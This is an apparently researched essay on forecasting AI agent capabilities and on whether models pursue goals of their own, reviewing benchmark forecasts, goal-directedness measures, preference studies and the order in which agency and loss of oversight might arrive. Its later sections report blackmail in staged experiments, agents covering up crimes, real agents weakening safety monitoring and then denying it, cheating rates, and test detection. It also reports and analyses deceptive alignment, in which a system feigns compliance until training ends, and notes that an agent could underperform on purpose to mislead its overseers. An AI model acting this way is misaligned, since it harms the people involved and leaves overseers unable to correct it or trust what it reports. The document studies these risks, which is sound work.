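The researchers chose this method after comparing six on past data from 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and predicted each later group's scores by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. For the leading models, the chosen method had a typical error (the root mean square) of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the release date and 11.9 for predicting them directly from the computation used in training. A version that replaced the Arena rating with a composite of other benchmarks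 did slightly better, at 8.2, but Arena ratings were available for nearly every leading model.

This was a fair test of the method, but it was easier than the real forecast. The six benchmarks covered skills such as knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, not work by agents. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the comparison gave little evidence of accuracy a year ahead.

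The forecast for the best agents was close. Anthropic reported about 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, six points below the prediction. When Pimpale and colleagues wrote, the best published result they knew of for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 62.2 per cent, so a forecast of no further progress would have been about 19 points too low.

The forecast for simple agents was much too low. In results published by the SWE-bench team, Opus 4.5 solved about 74 per cent of the problems with a minimal scaffold that gives a model little more than a command line, against a prediction of 54 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved about 33 per cent with Pimpale and colleagues' own simple scaffold, so they predicted only about half of the rise. The two scaffolds are not identical, and Opus 4.5 could reason at length before acting, which the simple forecast did not allow for. Pimpale and colleagues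 had warned that training models to use more computation when answering might make their forecasts too cautious, because nearly all of their data came from models that had improved mainly through more pretraining.

Pimpale and colleagues expected elaborate scaffolds to add 33 points in January 2026, but they added about seven. Developers had trained into the models much of what the scaffolds used to supply, such as writing a test and trying again after a failure. A forecast based on the best available systems held up despite this change, because skilled engineers had already been getting some of the same behaviour by other means. A forecast of what a model would do with little help failed, and that forecast is more relevant to the onset of agentic behaviour in the network itself.

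Pimpale and colleagues also gave dates, with much wider ranges. They expected the best agents to reach 90 per cent on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95 per cent range from October 2025 to September 2027. They expected agents to match the human experts' standard on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, around December 2026, but the range ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be much use for planning.

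### Marking a scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is more ambitious. It describes month by month how agents might improve until they automate AI research. Readers have been checking its predictions against events since it came out, and they disagree widely about how accurate it has been.

In August 2025, Aaron Staley pointed out in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) that the scenario predicted the best SWE-bench score would reach 85 per cent by the end of that month. The actual best score was 75 per cent, and Opus 4.5 was still below 85 per cent three months later. Another commenter looked at the time horizon for 80 per cent reliability, which the scenario's fastest curve put at four hours by the end of 2025. The time horizon of GPT-5, released that August, was 25 minutes.

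The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a similar correction that month in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought that much larger reinforcement learning runs might already have produced an 8-hour horizon at 50 per cent reliability. GPT-5's horizon was only 2 hours 17 minutes, and he concluded that progress was perhaps 50 per cent faster than the historical rate. Models passed 8 hours about six months later.

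By November 2026, assessments of the scenario differed more widely. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff used AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the tasks the scenario predicted AI could do were more than 100 times as long as those the companies' models could do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged from a METR study of Anthropic that progress was several months ahead of the scenario. METR had estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

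The two verdicts are compatible because they concern different predictions. AI can speed up research by doing thousands of short jobs well, even if it can't complete a month-long project alone. If both verdicts are right, the scenario overestimated how long agents could work unaided and underestimated how much they would speed up research. Naam also found that research inside the two companies was far messier than benchmark tasks, which is a good reason not to read a METR horizon as the length of real research project an agent can complete. But the scenario made claims about real research, so this messiness doesn't excuse a wrong forecast.

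### Which task comes next

Most of the successful forecasts here are of totals, such as the share of 500 repairs that the best agent completes. Totals can be predictable even when agents master each task suddenly. If agents master two new tasks out of 100 each month, the score rises smoothly by two points a month, even if nobody can predict which two tasks will be next. Pimpale and colleagues describe a 2024 study by David Owen that found this pattern in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. The computation used to train a model predicted its overall performance but not its performance on individual tasks.

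METR's repeated runs suggest why. Agents are far more consistent than they would be if they failed only through random slips, as in the 50-step calculation. With random slips alone, an agent with a 61 per cent chance at a task would get the same result in all six attempts only about 5 per cent of the time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Across all the AI systems that Nguyen and Fithian studied, every run had the same result in 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent.

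So an agent that fails a task usually lacks something the task requires, and trying again won't help. Once training provides the missing skill, the agent may go from never succeeding to always succeeding. The time a task takes people is a rough guide to when this will happen. Of the 19 tasks in METR's set that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. Outside software, human time may be hardly any use as a guide. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by METR on understanding video, and by another team on a broad range of economically useful tasks, where the time people needed did little to predict whether an AI would succeed.

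Whether a computer can check the result may be a better predictor. Reinforcement learning needs a score, so developers can train agents to repair programs far more easily than to choose research topics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes METR's November update, which included some tasks that a computer can't easily check. The models could complete a week's programming, but when they had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

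Extending that pattern into the future is risky because it reflects the training methods of 2024 to 2026. If developers found a reliable way to score judgement, perhaps by training one model to assess another's research plans, agents could quickly start to succeed at tasks they now always fail, in an order that no current trend predicts. The last such change, the spread of reinforcement learning on long tasks, is the most likely reason that Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for simple agents was 20 points too low. That change came from a method OpenAI had already announced when Pimpale and colleagues wrote.

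## 2024 to 2026: whether models pursue goals that nobody gave them

Benchmark scores and time horizons measure what agents can do when given a task. Whether a model also has aims of its own is a question of propensity, which is harder to answer because nearly every experiment starts with an instruction. Answering this question also requires a way to measure how strongly a system pursues any goal at all.

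### How much a goal helps to predict

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of goal-directedness based on Dennett's intentional stance. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or its right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. An observer who supposes that the mouse wants the cheese must also guess how reliably it acts on that wish. The measure uses whichever guess predicts best, which here is 80 per cent. The score for each choice is

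the average of ln(q) − ln(1/k),

where q is the probability that the observer gave to the move the mouse actually made, and k is the number of possible moves. The mouse therefore scores

(0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that moved at random would score 0. Scores add up over repeated choices, so after ten trials the first mouse would have about 6.9. This means that its moves are about 1,000 times as probable if it is pursuing the cheese as they are if it is moving at random.

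A mouse that always ran away from cheese would also score 0.69 on this measure, since its position relative to the cheese predicts its moves just as well. An observer who doesn't know the goal can search a class of possible goals for the one that predicts best, for example to check whether a program that recommends videos is steering its users' tastes. But a low score may mean either that the mouse doesn't care about cheese or that it has a poor sense of smell.

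Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

They asked eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to build the tallest tower they could from two of several blocks. A model could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were typically off by about 10 per cent, so it needed several to get a good estimate. The researchers also tested how accurately each model estimated a block's height when given only that task, and used the results to simulate the towers it could have built. If random pairs of blocks average 15 centimetres, the model's measuring skill would let it average 17, and its actual towers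 average 16, then it scores 0.5 because it achieved half of the possible improvement over random choice.

Most of the models scored below 1 on this and other tasks that involved planning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about a model.

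This test covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which could be why the models stopped measuring so soon. A low score might then reflect a competing aim that the developers had trained into the model but the prompt didn't mention.

### The key that opened nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, and examined its network. The model moved through grids towards a goal, one square at a time. It received the whole grid as text, so it never had to explore.

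On 7 by 7 grids, 97 per cent of the agent's moves were the best available, compared with 79 per cent on 15 by 15 grids and 67 per cent on the most maze-like grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The agent was therefore responding to the layout of each grid and had not just learned a fixed habit, such as heading for the bottom right.

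The researchers then blocked the way with a locked door, so the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. Three-quarters of its mistaken moves in that grid went towards the key. A third grid had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the agent collected the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4 per cent of the time against 75.5).

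Nobody had told the agent to collect useless keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction did not always override this association. That seems more likely than a separate goal of owning keys, because the agent ignored the key in 83 per cent of runs when fetching it meant a detour. When the routes with and without the key were equally short, an agent with no interest in keys would still have taken the one with the key some of the time. The agent's habit resembles the CoinRun agent's habit of running right, but it is weaker and was probably learned from text.

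To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes on its internal activity just before it began to reason about a move. The better kind of probe identified the contents of about 70 per cent of squares. It located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, but was poor at finding walls. Errors in this decoded map may explain some of the agent's mistakes, since on average 58 per cent of its mistaken moves would have been correct if the map had been accurate. Some of these moves must fit the map by chance, though, because from many squares two of the four directions lead towards the goal.

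The activity also contained traces of a plan. A decoder correctly predicted the model's next move 66 per cent of the time from the activity after reasoning, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. It correctly predicted all of the first five moves in 7.3 per cent of cases from the activity before reasoning, compared with 0.1 per cent by guessing.

The evidence does not show that the model uses this map to choose its actions. In preliminary experiments, altering the activity changed the agent's choices only when the researchers altered every layer at once. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, changing the stored plan at a single layer usually changed the agent's route. The goal that Arghal and colleagues decoded was the one in the prompt, so the study is better evidence about how a model pursues an assigned goal than about whether it has other goals.

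### What a mouse's record can settle

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that reaches the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, some protein in it, or to stop being hungry. All of these goals predict the same moves, and one can always come up with another by adding detail. In their view, a high score for goal-directedness shows only that a formal model fits the system.

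They also point out that the usual measures treat the agent as if it were alone. If two mice are competing for one piece of cheese and the first walks away from it, the second may be unable to tell whether the first is bluffing or has a bad sense of smell. A researcher testing a language model has a similar problem if the model can recognise a test.

The first objection is less damaging in practice than it sounds, because an experimenter can rule out some of the candidate goals by using a different kind of cheese or feeding the mouse beforehand. The remaining goals predict the same behaviour in every situation anyone has tried, but a forecaster needs to know whether they also do so in new situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that past behaviour may not be enough to predict what an agent will do in new situations, even when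 its goal is known.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, with the goal of helping as many patients as possible. It has learned exactly how each treatment works in ordinary patients. Treatment A succeeds in 40 per cent of them and treatment B in 60 per cent, so the AI prescribes B. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a healthy level. Two theories of how the treatments work fit every existing record perfectly. Under the first, A would succeed in 20 per cent of the new patients and B in 80 per cent, while under the second, A would succeed in 80 per cent and B in 40 per cent. Nobody can tell from the records which theory the AI has learned, or therefore which treatment it will choose.

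Bellot and colleagues also derive a condition under which the records do rule out a choice. It is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in the old data. For example, if nearly all the earlier patients had healthy blood pressure, the two theories' predictions could differ only slightly. The proof also assumes that people can only observe, but they could run a trial with the new patients or try to read the AI's theory from its internal activity, as Arghal and colleagues did with the map.

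### Parrots, property and power

A more direct approach is to have a model choose between outcomes and see whether its choices reveal stable preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 23 language models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each question offered two outcomes, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers then looked for scores that would explain its answers. In their formula, the chance of choosing x over y is

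Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where μ is an outcome's average value to the model, σ² is how much that value varies from one occasion to the next, and Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal curve. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average value and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84 per cent of the time.

The more capable a model was, the better the scores fit its choices. Mazeika and colleagues measured capability mostly by results on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Circular preferences, like those of the agent with the fruit, appeared in fewer than 1 per cent of samples from the largest models. These models also tended to value a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results. In answer to open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

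The models had some preferences that no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were more opposed to having their values changed. But their preference for non-coercive power did not grow with capability, and most of them were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force. Mazeika and colleagues note that none of this shows a model actively resisting changes to its values.

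This is roughly the trend expected from the argument from rational consistency, but the test's format helped to produce it. Models had to answer "A" or "B", with no option for having no preference, so the test could not directly reveal the gaps that Thornley described. Preferences also became more similar across models as capability rose, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlap in their pretraining text. Models may therefore be getting better at reproducing a consistent set of attitudes found in that text.

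Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences that seven newer models expressed in a questionnaire also affected what they did. They first confirmed that the preferences were consistent, as a fitted set of scores correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. They then gave the models writing tasks, including essays and translations, and told each model that a sponsor would bring about a particular outcome if its work was the best in a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low.

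Blinded judges preferred the work done for the models' favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were capable of better work, since judges preferred the result 77 per cent of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. The models also wrote worse when the prize was plainly harmful, so the stated consequences could affect their work. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes are not evidence of motives.

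There is some evidence on the other side. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when an agentic task led to a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive the money. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on performance. Perhaps preferences more easily influence whether a model agrees to help or carries on than how well it writes an essay. If so, the effect would matter most for agents, because they constantly decide whether to carry on.

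### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

A system that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to sort models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose two agents are each supposed to order 100 boxes. One orders 120 every time, so its bias² is 400 and its variance is 0. The other orders 80 half the time and 120 the other half, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 400. Their total error is the same, but only the first behaves as if it had a different goal. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

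The researchers measured variance's share of the error for Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family, generally with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Variance's share grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also less consistent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the trend was not only due to hard questions taking longer.

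The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were at least as inconsistent as smaller models' errors, though this trend was noisy. Variance's share of the error can rise even when a larger model makes less error overall and its answers vary less. For example, if bias² falls from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 20, variance's share rises from 40 to 67 per cent.

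Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their results are reassuring about the tasks they measured, where the right answer was clear and training had presumably rewarded it. But they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if developers reward the wrong thing. The study measured failures, whereas Soares's argument about long tasks concerns successes, which may still require a system to keep returning to the same target. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, but an agent can't average actions it has already taken and can't undo, such as sending an email.

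### Blackmail in an invented company

The best-known evidence of harmful aims comes from staged conflicts, such as those in *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), a set of experiments at Anthropic. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes the experiments as testing whether AI agents would threaten or harm company representatives who were defending the company's legitimate interests. In the most famous scenario, models acting as agents for a fictional company sometimes blackmailed an employee who might block their goal, after learning from the company's email that he was having an affair.

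This shows that a model can choose a harmful means that nobody suggested in order to protect a goal, as the theory of instrumental subgoals predicts. But the instructions usually gave the agent its goal, and the experimenters also supplied the obstacle and the secret. *I must delete the evidence* studies the reverse conflict, in which agents cover up crimes to serve their company's interests. An agent can therefore do harm by obeying its employer too closely, without any goal of its own.

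In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have read far too much into such experiments. They compare the experiments to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When the chimpanzee Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people took this as proof that she could form new phrases. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted all the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

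Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see the same faults in research on scheming, by which they mean covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. One fault is that it relies on anecdotes. A well-known example is that GPT-4 deceived a worker hired online into solving a test meant to keep out bots. It is less well known that a researcher had suggested hiring the worker and did the browsing. Another fault is that the research lacks control conditions. In a study of models cheating at chess, the researchers counted some unexpected moves as attempted hacks, although bad players also make unexpected moves.

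They also argue that the behaviour often seems menacing because of the story around it. If a prompt tells a model to finish its work whatever happens and also to shut down, the instructions conflict, and the model will sometimes follow the first. A model told to recommend one dessert may waver in the same way when it learns that another is better, but this would alarm nobody. They note that, according to the blackmail study's own supplementary material, the scenario excluded other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Just as an actor who plays a gangster need not be one, a model's behaviour when it plays a ruthless employee tells us little about how it will behave elsewhere.

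These are good reasons not to treat blackmail in an invented office as evidence of how often models would blackmail people in real ones, or of a hidden wish to survive. They offer less reassurance about harm, because an agent with access to a real company's email could hurt an employee by threatening them even if it were playing a part. Summerfield and colleagues accept that future systems may scheme, and want better experiments for that reason. It would be useful to run the dessert test alongside each alarming scenario. If a model resisted shutdown much more often than it ignored an equally conflicting instruction about dessert, confusion alone would not explain the difference.

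### Ten rounds with nothing to do

If the goals in an experiment tend to come from the experimenter, one remedy is to give the models no goals. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models a memory that lasted between rounds and a way to message a human operator, and told them in the prompt that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten rounds and ended each round by writing itself a note for the next.

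The agents' behaviour fell into three patterns. In seven of the 18 runs, they invented a project. In one run, OpenAI's o3 studied how ants find food, devised a search method that uses repellent as well as attractive scents, wrote a program to test it and then checked the program for bugs, although it could not run it. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. For example, a Gemini agent wrongly predicted its own first action in the next round. In the other seven runs, the agents wrote philosophy about their own nature. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy, while Grok 4 followed a different pattern in each run.

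No agent asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools or tried to continue after the session ended. This counts against the idea that any capable model will seek power as soon as nobody is directing it. The evidence is limited because the agents had only ten rounds and could do nothing but use their memory and send messages. An agent without a long-term goal also has little use for power, so the theory of instrumental subgoals gives much less reason to expect power-seeking here than in a scenario where the agent has something to protect.

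The agents also had some direction from the prompt, which described them as designed for "continuous exploration" and required them to choose what to explore. Most of what they did could count as following that instruction. Szeider ran the models at settings that make their output less random, which may have made the runs more alike, though Grok 4's runs still varied.

### Outside the laboratory

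Evidence from real use is not open to the objection that researchers scripted the scenario. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News.

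Weakening a monitor and concealing the change are both close to what theorists of instrumental subgoals expected. But in both cases the agents were working on assigned tasks, and an agent can remove an obstacle to finishing a task without wanting to be free of supervision. The cases show that such behaviour happens outside experiments, but we cannot tell how often from a count of 19 without knowing how many jobs went well. We also cannot use such counts to rank companies, because a company that discloses more will look worse.

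In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how often models cheat in 25 scenarios where an agent can cheat on its task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Even the lowest rate would mean 8,000 cases in a million similar runs. But cheating is weak evidence that a model has a goal of its own, as Turner argued about hard-coded test answers.

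### Predicting propensity

Capability explains some of these results. Preferences became more consistent as models' general knowledge improved, which the older theory had led people to expect. Capability is a weaker guide to what models prefer. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models were not keener on either of the two kinds of power they measured, but were more reluctant to have their values changed. Everitt and colleagues found no strong relation between models' abilities and how fully they used them.

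The differences between models suggest that training influences these behaviours. The cheating rates of the two Google models on Gray Swan's tracker differ nearly eightfold. GPT-5.6 Sol stood out for cheating when METR tested it in June, but by December OpenAI's newer model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's results. Although the tests were different, these results don't support the expectation that cheating keeps growing with capability. The behaviour of idle agents also varied partly by developer, and both OpenAI models always started projects. In the insecure-code experiments, changing the training prompts prevented a model from becoming malicious.

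Capability can still matter, because a more capable model can find more ways to cheat, and its developer may have to train harder to keep the rate of cheating down. Models from different companies differ in size, data and post-training, so comparing them can't show how much each factor matters. None of these studies predicted the rate for a future model and then checked the prediction, as Pimpale and colleagues did with software repairs.

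A developer could separate the effects of model size and post-training by giving base models of several sizes the same post-training, then giving copies of one base model different kinds. If cheating rose steadily with size, an outsider could forecast it much as they would a benchmark score. If it varied mainly with the kind of post-training, a forecaster would have to know what the developer intended to reward, which companies seldom publish in detail and may change between models.

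## Why it matters whether agency comes before or after oversight is lost

Without reliable forecasts of what a system will tend to do, developers mostly find out by letting it act, then use further training to remove behaviour they don't like. This works only if the system starts acting while people can still see and correct its mistakes.

### Late containers

Three moments matter here: when a system's world model becomes good enough to include the system itself, its training and the people who oversee it; when the system becomes able to pursue an aim throughout a long task; and when people can no longer see and correct what it does. Seeing a mistake is not always enough to correct it. For example, engineers might watch a program mismanage a power grid but be unable to switch the program off without causing a blackout.

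Suppose a freight company trains a system to deliver containers on time, but training instead gives it the aim of keeping late containers out of the company's records. If the system learns to carry out long tasks before it knows much about its training or the clerks who check its work, it may simply delete the entry for a late container. The customer complains, a clerk finds the gap and the company retrains the system. The mistake does little harm, and the developers learn something about what their training produces.

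If the system knows about the clerks before it can handle long tasks, its first attempts may be harder to catch, because it might delete only entries that nobody is likely to check. The company can still correct the system, but only after someone notices the deletions.

The worst order is for the system to become an agent after oversight is lost. For years it only recommends schedules, and because the clerks keep the records themselves, its advice gives little sign that its aim is wrong. Meanwhile the schedules become too complicated for anyone to follow. When the company lets the system manage bookings and records at every port, its aim starts to affect its actions, and nobody can intervene.

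People could also lose oversight of agents that have no information about being overseen. For example, the company might run ten thousand simple booking programs and lose track of their combined effect. Because no program would be concealing its actions, investigators could reconstruct what went wrong, though perhaps too late to prevent the damage.

Early agency has drawbacks too. Later training may change a system's aims, so a method that fixed the deleted entries in one version may not make the next version honest. Early agents can also speed up the loss of oversight. If they handle bookings well for a year, the company may dismiss the clerks, especially if its competitors have already done so.

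### Ten presses of a button

Some of these orders are less likely than others, because an agent that is good at long tasks has to know something about its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a precise version of this requirement in *General agents contain world models*. In their environment, there are a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of an action's results don't change over time. The agent receives goals of up to n steps, including goals it can achieve in either of two ways. For every such goal, its chance of success only has to be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate.

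Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular result. Richens and colleagues show that one can work out P from the agent's behaviour alone, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

When an outcome has even odds and an agent succeeds half as often as the best possible one, the error in the estimated probability is at most 10 percentage points if the agent can handle goals of 101 steps. For goals of 10,001 steps, it is at most one point. Even an unreliable agent must therefore encode accurate knowledge of its environment if it can handle long enough goals.

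In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices. Suppose a robot presses a worn lift button that works 70 per cent of the time, and an experimenter wants to recover that figure from the robot's behaviour. The experimenter tells the robot to press the button ten times and to aim for either more than r successes or at most r. A good robot aims for more than 2 when r is 2, and for at most 9 when r is 9. As the experimenter raises r one step at a time, the best possible robot switches at 7, where "at most r" becomes the more likely outcome. A switch at 7 means that the button works between about 64 and 74 per cent of the time. With 100 presses, a switch at 70 would narrow this range to about one percentage point. A less reliable robot may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate rougher. Repeating the procedure for every action and state produces a complete world model.

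An agent that cares only about its next step doesn't need such a model. A robot choosing between two buttons for a single press has to know which one is more reliable, but not how reliable either is. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing definite about the odds from such an agent's behaviour.

They also tested the method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The models they recovered became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The original proof assumes that the agent can observe its whole environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that can observe only part of it.

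The converse does not follow, because a system can have an excellent world model without being an agent. A phone's route planner is a small-scale example. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers also use "world model" for programs that generate video and for learned simulators. Such a program can show how a dropped cup will shatter without dropping one. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a very knowledgeable system will start to act. It shows that an agent's behaviour encodes knowledge of the world, but not that the agent uses this knowledge to plan.

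The theorem means that an agent can't become broadly skilled at long tasks before it knows the environment where those tasks happen. For a warehouse robot, that knowledge may cover shelves and boxes but not training or overseers. But if the robot's success depends on whether a supervisor interrupts it, it has to encode how supervisors behave. An agent that works among people will therefore probably learn something about its overseers as it becomes skilled, so it will spend less time being capable but ignorant of them.

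Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could use the procedure to find out what an agent knows, even without access to its network. It should work best on the most capable agents, which people most need to understand. But it relies on the agent trying to achieve every goal it receives, so an agent that deliberately performed badly could mislead its overseers.

### Knowledge before skill

Language models acquired broad knowledge years before they could do long tasks, and people draw opposite conclusions from this.

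The hopeful reading is that a system learns concepts of human values before it forms goals. A model that has read millions of complaints, contracts and apologies can already represent the difference between delivering a container on time and hiding that it is late. Later training would then only have to connect the model's choices to that distinction. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar possibility, in which a system first learns what its developers are rewarding and its aim then comes to "point to" that knowledge. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, had no concept of what its developers wanted, so training could easily leave it with a habit of running to the right.

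The worry is that the same text also explains how developers train and test AI. Hubinger and colleagues expect a learned optimiser to begin with an aim that only roughly matches the intended one, and the match to improve later, if at all. If the system comes to understand its training while the match is still rough, it could use that knowledge to score well without its aim changing. The freight system would deliver on time for as long as someone was scoring it, because it would expect to be retrained if it tampered with the records.

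### Two corners of a grid

Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and illustrate it with a robot on a grid of nine squares. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but its own aim is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five runs, and the developers can change it after each of the first two runs, but not later. If it goes to B on the first run, they will change it so that it always goes to A, and it will have reached B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, they will leave it unchanged, and it can go to B on the remaining three.

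This strategy makes sense only under three conditions:

- The robot's aim extends past the next change to its weights. A robot that cared only about the current run would go straight to B, and training would correct it.
- It knows that training is selecting it for some objective, and roughly what that objective is. Otherwise it would have no reason to give up B on the first run.
- It expects the threat of being changed to end. If it expected training to continue for ever, it would gain nothing by waiting. The expectation doesn't have to be correct.

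Language models probably come closest to meeting the condition about knowledge. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues gave the example of an agent that forecasts the prices of technology shares, and could work out its own situation if its developers gave it news about AI. They suggested limiting such information, but that is hard with models that learn from much of the internet. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that notices a test may give the answers its examiners expect, but it could simply be repeating a pattern from its training text, in which careful answers usually follow exam questions.

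The same reading could teach a model that training ends and that companies then release the result. There is much less evidence for the condition that the model has a lasting aim. Hubinger and colleagues thought it unclear when training would favour such an aim, and considered it most plausible where an agent's actions in one run affect later runs. Developers who want agents to do month-long projects have a reason to create such conditions. Even then, a model that keeps an aim throughout a project could still lose it when its weights change.

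If a system did meet all three conditions, further training might not change its real aim, because that aim would no longer affect its behaviour during training. Hubinger and colleagues call this "crystallizing". Training would favour systems that were better at working out what their developers wanted and at judging when they could safely stop cooperating. Overseers therefore have their best chance of correcting a wrong aim before this point, while it still causes visible mistakes. The misbehaviour that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 suggests that agents' faults are still visible, though we can't tell from it how many go unnoticed.

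### Plans waiting for an agent

Tools can make the late onset of agency more dangerous even if they never become agents themselves. If developers build excellent forecasting and planning programs first, any later agent can use them, so the first system with a harmful aim would not have to learn how to plan. That could remove the period writers on AI risk once expected, in which the first agents would plan poorly and improve gradually, giving people time to study them. This resembles a "hardware overhang", in which a new program can immediately run on a large stock of fast computers built for other purposes.

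Some people conclude from this that, since someone will build agents anyway, it would be safer to speed up work on agents and slow down work on planning tools, so that agents arrive while the store is still small. The argument also counts against some safety research. If studying how a planning program works internally makes its plans more reliable, later agents will benefit too. They may benefit more than people do if the improvement only brings the program up to human level, because people can already plan that well. Research that also makes agents safer would not have this drawback.

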